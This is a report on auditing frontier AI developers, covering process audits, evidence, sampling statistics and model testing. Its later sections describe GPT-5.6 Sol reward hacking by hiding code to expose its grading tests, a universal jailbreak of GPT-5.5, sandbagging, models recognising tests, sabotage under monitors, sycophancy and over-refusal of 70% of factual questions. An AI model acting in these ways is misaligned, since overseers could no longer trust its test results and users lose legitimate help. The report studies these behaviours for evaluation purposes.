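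Process auditors can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for AI. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers the firms that issue the certificates, including the competence of their staff. Because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A developer could therefore be certified without having decided how dangerous a model would have to be for it to cancel a release.

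*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a compliance review, in which an auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and an adequacy review, in which the auditor checks whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable. A company can do well in a compliance review if its framework requires very little of it.

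In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI examined how much the companies promise. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion meant that the company had not mentioned the practice. One researcher gave the initial scores for how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another gave those for governance, and two more checked everything for consistency.

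Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

For an auditor, the reasons for the low scores are more useful than the totals. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", which is too vague for them to violate. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI did quantify its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and sustained for several months. An auditor could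 check that against the company's records, though the auditor and the company would first have to agree on how to measure an improvement.

The researchers scored documents and did not examine what the companies do. They give xAI as an example of how the two can differ. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds that were in its draft framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded the draft thresholds, but an auditor checking compliance with the final version would have found no breach on that point.

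The study's scores also involve judgement, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored. The study is therefore a better guide to where a compliance audit would run into difficulty than to which company is safest.

### Turning a promise into a test

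Suppose a developer commits to keeping its safety case accurate after it releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An auditor could grade the commitment, which takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to understand, but two auditors might well give different grades.

Homewood and colleagues describe a more exact method that is common in finance. Before the audit, the company or a firm it hires breaks each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that reduce a risk. Their mock example has five controls for the safety case, including naming two staff members to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random set of controls and reports any deviations.

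Controls are easier to check than promises, but a company that writes its own controls can make them too easy to satisfy. All five of these controls could be in place while the safety case was badly out of date, because staff can hold a quarterly review without changing anything. So the auditor has to assess whether the controls would achieve their aim before checking whether staff carry them out.

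Auditors can use a maturity scale to assess work that a yes-or-no question can't capture. Homewood and colleagues apply one to forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous capability. At the lowest of five levels, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, which companies often set as their target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results. At the highest, an auditor can recalculate how accurate the forecasts were. Building such a scale takes a lot of resources, and companies rarely use them for compliance.

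### Following a decision through the records

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | Whether the company has suitable controls |
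| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings the auditor attends, walkthroughs of a task | How people do the work in practice |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, the auditor's own tests | Whether technical safeguards work as the company claims |

They suggest that a company wanting a minimal review could offer only structural evidence. This would cost little and expose few secrets, but the auditor would learn mainly what the company intends to do.

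For example, a company's framework might require staff to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a safety committee to review the results before release. The auditor picks a released model and traces it back to the committee's approval, the report the members read, and the logs of the tests behind that report. The auditor then checks that the dates are in the right order and that staff tested the same version that the company released.

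The auditor also has to trace results forwards, from the test logs to the committee, because an auditor who starts with the report won't find bad results that staff left out of it.

Process audits depend on people having kept records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry, and that poor logging adds to the problem. Mökander and colleagues suggest building the audit trail from documents such as model cards and datasheets, which describe a model's tests and its training data. These documents are useful, but an email from the week of a decision is better evidence of what people knew at the time than a summary prepared for publication or for the auditor.

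Interviews can fill the gaps. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Many also gain from a successful release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting channels and clear statements from managers about what staff may say. Auditors can also check interviews against the records and interview staff the company did not propose.

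### Testing whether a control works

A control may be poorly designed, so that it would not reduce the risk even if everyone followed it, or it may be well designed but lack what auditors call operating effectiveness, meaning that it does not work in practice. SOC 2 reports, which technology companies commission on matters such as data security, come in two types that reflect this distinction. The auditor assesses the design of the controls at one date for a Type 1 report, and also tests how they operated over a period for a Type 2 report.

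Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give two examples of companies that had written procedures but failed in practice. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents before hackers breached its systems in 2017, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. At Boeing, auditors of the 737 MAX programme found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

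Auditors usually test operating effectiveness on a sample. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every request for access to a model's weights, and it received 4,000 requests last year. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that all have both approvals. If 5% of all the requests had lacked an approval, the chance of drawing 59 with both would have been 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it would have been lower if more than 5% had lacked one. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the requests lacked an approval.

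A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, since the corresponding chance is 5.1%. If the auditor finds one request without both approvals, reaching the same conclusion requires a sample of 93 with no second exception. The auditor should fix this size in advance, because enlarging a sample after a bad result weakens the conclusion.

Even a sample with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of just under 5%, or 199 of the 4,000 requests, any one of which could have let someone steal the weights. For a control like this, the auditor should also have software check all 4,000 records for missing approvals, and then look by hand at the unusual ones, such as requests to copy an entire model. Random sampling works best when there are many similar records and a single failure does little harm.

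Decisions to release a model are few and important. Suppose the developer makes eight major releases in a year, and the safety committee never saw the test results for one of them. One in eight is 12.5%, so "fewer than 5%" can only mean none. An auditor who examined seven of the eight would still have a one in eight chance of missing the bad one, which is too high for 95% confidence, so the auditor has to examine every release.

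Eight clean releases are also limited evidence of how a company will behave next year. A company that skipped a required step in 30% of its releases, at random, would still have about a 6% chance of getting through eight without a lapse. Real lapses are probably not random, as they are more likely when a competitor has just launched something. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, which would give an auditor only three or four a year to examine.

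With so few cases, the auditor has to learn more from each one. The minutes may show that committee members asked hard questions, attached conditions or delayed a launch. If the committee approved all eight releases without comment, the decisions may have been easy or the committee may be unable to say no, and the auditor cannot tell which by counting signatures. The auditor can also create cases by asking staff to run through their response to an imaginary incident, a kind of test that Homewood and colleagues include among their technical evidence.

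### Findings and follow-up

A useful finding describes the rule, what happened, why it happened and what could result. Managers can learn what to fix from "The committee approved the March release two days before staff finished the biological tests, because the launch date had already been announced", but not from "partially compliant". Homewood and colleagues also allow a reviewer to report that the evidence was insufficient to decide. That finding should reflect worse on the company than it might seem to, because a developer that can't show it kept a commitment has failed at part of its job, even if it did keep it.

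Mökander and colleagues would send the full report to the company's managers and directors, and extracts to law enforcers and to companies that build on the model. They leave it to the developer to act on the recommendations. In the most thorough approach Homewood and colleagues suggest, the company would delay certain development or release decisions until it complied in key areas. They list a stricter option, waiting until it complied everywhere, but don't suggest it. That seems sensible, since a release should wait for a missing safety test but not for a missing signature on a training record.

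The auditor then has to come back after the company has used the new procedure, to check whether it works in practice. If the company changes how its committee works in September but has no major release until January, nobody can test the change on a real decision before then.

### The AstraZeneca audit

Researchers seldom get to watch a process audit, and the fullest account predates the spread of language models. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its use of AI. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once.

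AstraZeneca published principles for ethical AI in November 2020 and hired a large professional services firm in late 2021 to check how far its staff had adopted them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked in depth at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. The auditors did not test any AI system, and Mökander and Floridi call the audit relatively light.

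Much of the difficulty was finding out what to audit. Some managers said they used ordinary statistics and had no AI projects. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to identify projects. An auditor cannot draw a random sample of a company's systems from an incomplete list, and the people who choose the cases may leave out the awkward ones. A language-model developer knows which models it has released, but an auditor would also need a full list of the models the developer's staff use and the experimental versions it has trained.

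AstraZeneca's divisions also ran their own governance, and they understood the word "risk" differently. Research staff thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca's staff nor the auditors could fully see the data behind systems the company had bought from suppliers. One employee said they had tried and failed to get access to the training data for one system.

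The auditors avoided checklists and asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. One of them said the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. The prospect of the audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and to set up procedures they could show the auditors. Some employees worried that colleagues were preparing for the audit rather than for the problems it covered.

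The case shows that a large company can go through a process audit at a moderate cost, and that the audit can prompt it to act. It doesn't show whether AstraZeneca's AI became safer, because the researchers set out to describe the audit and did not measure its effects on the systems. Neither this paper nor *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a later account of two years of the same programme, is independent evidence that the programme succeeded. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the first paper discloses, and contributors to the later account included members of AstraZeneca's data office who had helped to run the programme.

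### Internal auditors as a source of evidence

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a lot. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should have a permanent team to check their risk management and report to the board. In the model he uses, the staff who build and run the systems are the first line of defence, specialists in risk and compliance are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The auditors' reports are valuable because they are independent of the other two lines. He also warns that internal auditors add friction, can be captured by senior managers, and help only if they are good enough to recognise bad practice.

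Few developers had given internal auditors such a role in their safety frameworks. At least seven of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on this point, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are listed companies, which normally have internal auditors, so they probably scored zero because their frameworks give those auditors no part in managing AI risk.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. An in-house team knows the company and can work with secrets inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it understands the company's systems less well and needs the company to share more information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists when necessary.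 The most sensitive evidence could stay with the internal team, or even with the chief audit executive alone.

External auditors could then use the internal team's work. Financial auditors already do this under the international standard ISA 610. They first have to judge whether the internal auditors are objective and competent and work systematically, and they must repeat some of the work themselves. In an AI company, the internal team might follow every release as it happened, and the external auditor could recheck two or three of them from the original records. The external auditor would also want to know who sets the chief audit executive's pay, whether the board acted on unwelcome findings, and whether internal auditors had checked safeguards they helped design.

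This would save time and limit how widely secrets are shared, but it weakens the evidence about the most secret material. If only the chief audit executive has seen a document, the external auditor is relying on one employee's account of it. METR accepted a version of this when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report largely from the company's written answers. The arrangement is reasonable as long as the auditor says which conclusions depend on it.

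### Good paperwork around an unsafe model

Critics of process audits say that a company can have excellent procedures and still have an unsafe model. One AstraZeneca employee, surprised that the auditors were discussing assumptions and documentation, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend process audits but concede that they can verify claims about how a company manages quality, not the effects a system will have as it interacts with a changing world.

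One reply is that the objection describes a bad process audit. An auditor who only read Equifax's policies would have been satisfied, but one who checked the company's servers against the list of known weaknesses would have found the ones that nobody had fixed. To test operating effectiveness in this way, auditors need operational and technical evidence that companies are reluctant to give. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored committed the company to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on a model's capabilities, but not that the report was right.

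Tests of the model can't replace a process audit, because they miss failures in the company's security and internal procedures. Mökander and colleagues think process audits can directly reduce some harms, such as malicious use, because the auditor can examine who gets access to the model and on what terms. In their view, process audits can also reduce leaks of private information, because the auditor can examine how the company chose its training data. They expect only an indirect benefit for discrimination and misinformation, and for these they recommend testing the model and the products built on it.

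Critics still have a strong case that a process audit can miss a flawed test. A developer may design its controls well, follow them on every release and keep perfect records, yet use a test for biological weapons knowledge that a dangerous model would pass. The process auditor would find that staff ran the test on the right version and that the committee read the result, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the result was correct.

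## Technology audits: testing how the model behaves

A technology auditor checks a developer's test for biological weapons knowledge by testing the model again. The auditor might ask harder questions, give the model a search engine and scientific software, or use a version that the developer has not trained to refuse such requests, to see whether the result is still reassuring.

Most technology audits of language models test the model's capabilities, safeguards or alignment. A capability test measures what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A safeguard test measures how well the protections work, including the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block them. An alignment test examines whether the model tries to do what its developers and users intend, for example whether it lies about having finished a task. If a model refuses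 every question about explosives, that is good evidence about its safeguards but doesn't show how much it knows about explosives.

| Target | What the auditor tries to bring out | A mistake that makes the model look safer than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model's best performance | Allowing too little time or too few tools, or mistaking refusals for inability |
| Safeguards | The strongest attack a realistic adversary could make | Trying only attacks that are weaker than real ones |
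| Alignment | Bad behaviour the model might choose when it has the chance | Using a test that the model recognises |

The auditor also has to decide whether to test the bare model or a product built on it. Mökander and colleagues put the two in separate layers of their scheme. The difference matters more now that many products let a model act over many steps. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it instructions and tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. A good harness can let a model finish tasks it would otherwise fail, and good filters can make a product safer than the model inside it, so a result for one may not apply to the other. Products are also harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a system to several interacting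 agents adds sources of variation to the result.

### Turning a claim into a measurement

The auditor needs a claim that testing could show to be false. "The model gives safe medical advice" is too vague. An auditor could test the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 of a product's answers about medicines recommend a dangerous dose, once pharmacists have defined a dangerous dose and the auditor has decided which users' questions to include.

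A test can be precise and still not measure what its designers intend. The extent to which it does is called its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed to check tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. They could check whether a test covered every important part of the concept, and whether its results agreed with those of other tests for the same concept and not with those of tests for something else.

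Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the second kind of comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. For several safety concepts, including bias and refusal, the rankings often agreed only weakly. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

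One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. It includes a question that says Maria and John went to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a developer could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reasoning, even if the model remained just as prejudiced.

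"Bias" may cover several different things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, so weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that any of them is bad. Some benchmarks did well in their analysis. As the tests' designers would expect, models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on answering harmless ones that sound alarming. An auditor who wants to rely on a safety score should probably run at least two tests that differ in design and read many of the questions and answers.

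The right test cases depend on the claim being tested. To estimate how often something goes wrong, the auditor needs a random sample of what real users ask. To learn whether it can go wrong at all, the auditor should search for the hardest cases, by hand or with another model that generates attacks. If expert attackers get past a model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 30% of ordinary conversations go wrong. A sample of ordinary conversations with no failures is also no evidence that the safeguards would stop an expert.

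### Drawing out the behaviour

Elicitation means getting a model to show the behaviour the auditor is looking for. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the auditor gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, and the score looks the same either way.

Much of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about this problem. It recommends a different set-up for each of three kinds of claim. To estimate what a model can do, an auditor should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, the auditor should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or harnesses in advance. To judge safeguards, the auditor should use the strongest attack the relevant kind of adversary could credibly mount.

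The token budget alone can change a result a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when auditors can measure success over repeated attempts. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

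Weak elicitation can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. The institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that got the model to help with the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried the attack from one step to the next. Testers who only typed attacks by hand might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

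OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but most of this advice would make the models look more dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously. The company does benefit from the playbook's warning that testers can overstate a weakness in its safeguards by assuming an attacker has too large a budget. The point is fair, but the auditor rather than the developer should decide what a realistic attacker could spend. OpenAI also asks auditors who measure capabilities to run its models in Codex at least as a baseline. This seems sensible because many users have Codex, as long as auditors are free to try something better.

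In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Several of the audits it agreed to six months later tested for misalignment.

### Scoring, and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

A question with one right answer is easy to score. When an agent has worked on a task for hours, the auditor also has to check that it did the task rather than finding a shortcut to a high score, which is called reward hacking.

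METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task typically takes a person. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After human reviewers checked the successful runs and disqualified those that involved reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

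| How METR treated the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

Counting the cheating runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

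METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores, so the conclusion was less independent than one based on METR's own measurements. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another auditor might get a different result from the same model. In METR's late November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

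Scores can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. A model will score too high if the answers were in its training data or it can find them online, which is why the playbook favours private or new tasks. It will score too low if it refuses some tasks, a necessary file is missing, or the official answer is wrong. An auditor has to read what the model did to catch most of these problems, and has to do so every time because a new model may fail or cheat in new ways.

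### What 3,000 clean answers can show

Suppose that an auditor gives a model 3,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers. The calculation is the one a process auditor uses for a clean sample of 59 approvals. If the true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor finds the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

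If a model shows no failures in 3,000 test cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of cases. A bound of 0.1% requires about 2,995 cases by the exact calculation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure and applies the method to software that reads financial documents.

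If people send the model 10 million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. This multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate, a first approximation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure. Ten thousand rude answers a day would be embarrassing, while even one set of usable instructions for a nerve agent could be a disaster. To bring the bound down to 10 failures a day, the auditor would need about 3 million clean answers.

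A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 16,000 failures a day. Readers often cannot tell how uncertain a published score is. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real queries. If the auditor wrote all 3,000 in English, but 1% of real queries were in languages in which the model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, the model would fail 20,000 times a day. That is twice the supposed maximum, and more testing in English would not reveal these failures.

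The answers must also be independent. If the auditor ran each of 300 prompts ten times, and the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, then the test is closer to 300 cases than to 3,000 and the bound is nearer 1%. Running each prompt only once, however, can miss failures that depend on chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found prompts that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Hardly any ordinary user would see such an answer, but an attacker can automate the attempts. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

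Researchers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the bad behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of prompts increases, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. In the example, 3,000 tests would therefore allow forecasts for up to 3 million queries, which is still less than a third of one day's traffic.

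Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. If many of the recorded species turned up only once, there are probably more to find. A tester can check the bound after every case and stop once it is low enough. An ordinary confidence bound would be unsuitable for this, because repeated checking gives the tester many chances to get a favourable number by luck. The basic method assumes that the test cases come from real use. The researchers extend it to imperfect automatic graders and to test cases that differ from real use in known ways, but an auditor who doesn't know how they differ can't correct for the difference.

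Dangerous tasks with several stages need a different calculation. An agent may almost never complete the whole task, so auditors often start it at the beginning of each stage. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that fails all ten of its attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, auditors can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. A report of the forty failures that doesn't state which case applies omits the most important fact. Both figures also assume that the agent would do no better in the real world than it did from the auditor's prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

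### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' filters, so the results describe the models and not ChatGPT or the Claude products. A competitor is an unusual auditor because it has the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, but also a commercial stake in the result. In this case, each company also knew that its own models were the subject of a report the other was about to publish.

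For its broadest test, Anthropic had one Claude model play the users and another score the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with things like planning attacks on sporting events. o3 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Anthropic's testers call the 250 prompts that started the conversations fairly arbitrary, and they warn that only clear differences between models are meaningful, not the scores themselves.

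Elicitation affected the results of both companies' tests. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In another test, the models had to carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, and Claude models succeeded much more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so may have hurt OpenAI's reasoning models most. OpenAI built nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. This could have made Anthropic's models look better, although the two companies' models schemed at similar rates.

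OpenAI also found that automatic grading could exaggerate differences between models. It tested 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguises, and the Claude models seemed to resist somewhat less well than o3 and o4-mini. After people reviewed many of the errors, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark a model down for redirecting a request politely instead of refusing it bluntly. In some cases the Claude models resisted attacks in less common languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they did not understand the language. A grader would count this as a success for the safeguards, but the resistance could disappear in a later model that understands Guaraní better.

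In the tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models rarely made things up, but they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. An auditor who counted only false statements would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question.

The exercise is therefore poor evidence about which company's models were safer, and neither company claimed otherwise. It is better evidence that particular failures can happen. A test conversation in which a model helps plan an attack shows that it can do so, even if nobody knows how often it would in real use.

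### Models that recognise a test

The auditor has a deeper problem if the model can detect that it is being tested. It may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a capability test (sandbagging). It may also behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). In all six models examined in *Evaluation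 Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could also use internal signals to separate test prompts from real ones fairly well, without asking the models.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. *EvalDetectBench* treats its scores as an upper limit on what models notice, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which the paper did not test.

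Apollo Research's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, show how hard the results are to interpret. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The high scores could therefore have come from an honest model or from one that recognized the test.

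Test awareness weakens some results more than others. If a model completes a difficult task without cheating, it can do the task, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Reassuring results, such as good behaviour in an alignment test or a low score on a dangerous skill, are the most doubtful.

One response is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations people had had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the beginning of each and had the new model write the next reply. This also makes the tests more representative, because the prompts come from actual users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5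 models.

Old conversations, which the method relies on, contain few examples of what people will do with abilities the old model lacked, and finding a rare failure still takes a very large number of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a supplement to targeted tests and red-teaming. Outsiders who tried it with public conversations would also have to deal with the style of the model that wrote them. *EvalDetectBench* found that regenerating the last nine messages of a conversation did not remove all traces of the original model.

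If the developer gives them access, auditors can also read the model's reasoning or examine its internals for signs that it suspects a test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, and it does not think ordinary testing before release could settle the question. Developers would then struggle to show that a model had really improved, since better concealment would produce similar test results.

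Some researchers are more optimistic about what tests have shown so far. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research accepts that testers can often infer little about settings they did not try, but he told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

### Results that expire

OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on each other's models on 27 August 2025. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so the report on its models was already out of date as a guide to ChatGPT.

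An audit report can at least make clear what it applies to. OpenAI recommends that auditors state the claim, describe the tasks, and identify the exact model, harness, tools and safeguards. It also recommends that they report the budget, how they elicited the behaviour, and how they checked for problems such as cheating, contamination and test awareness. These details let a reader see which later changes would undermine the result. If an auditor shows that a model can carry out a cyberattack, its successor probably can too, but evidence that a model cannot do so may be worthless a few months later. Safeguards can be strengthened or weakened at any time, which is a reason to repeat some tests after release.

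Auditors often get too little time to test even the version they are given. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the shortfall.

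The timing of an audit can also prevent the most important test, that of the final safeguards. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI changed the safeguards before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the institute was unable to verify the final configuration. OpenAI said that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. That may well be true, but the institute's published finding was about the earlier safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's account of the final ones.

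## How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

SecureBio had to cut back its tests of Astra because it had too few days. Besides time, a developer controls which parts of the model and which records an auditor can reach, and it can limit how many questions the auditor asks. An auditor negotiating these terms needs to know which of them would change the result.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access to models with terms from software testing, such as "black-box" and "white-box". It adds "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer made the model and how people use it. The classification also refers to activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, and gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change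 the result.

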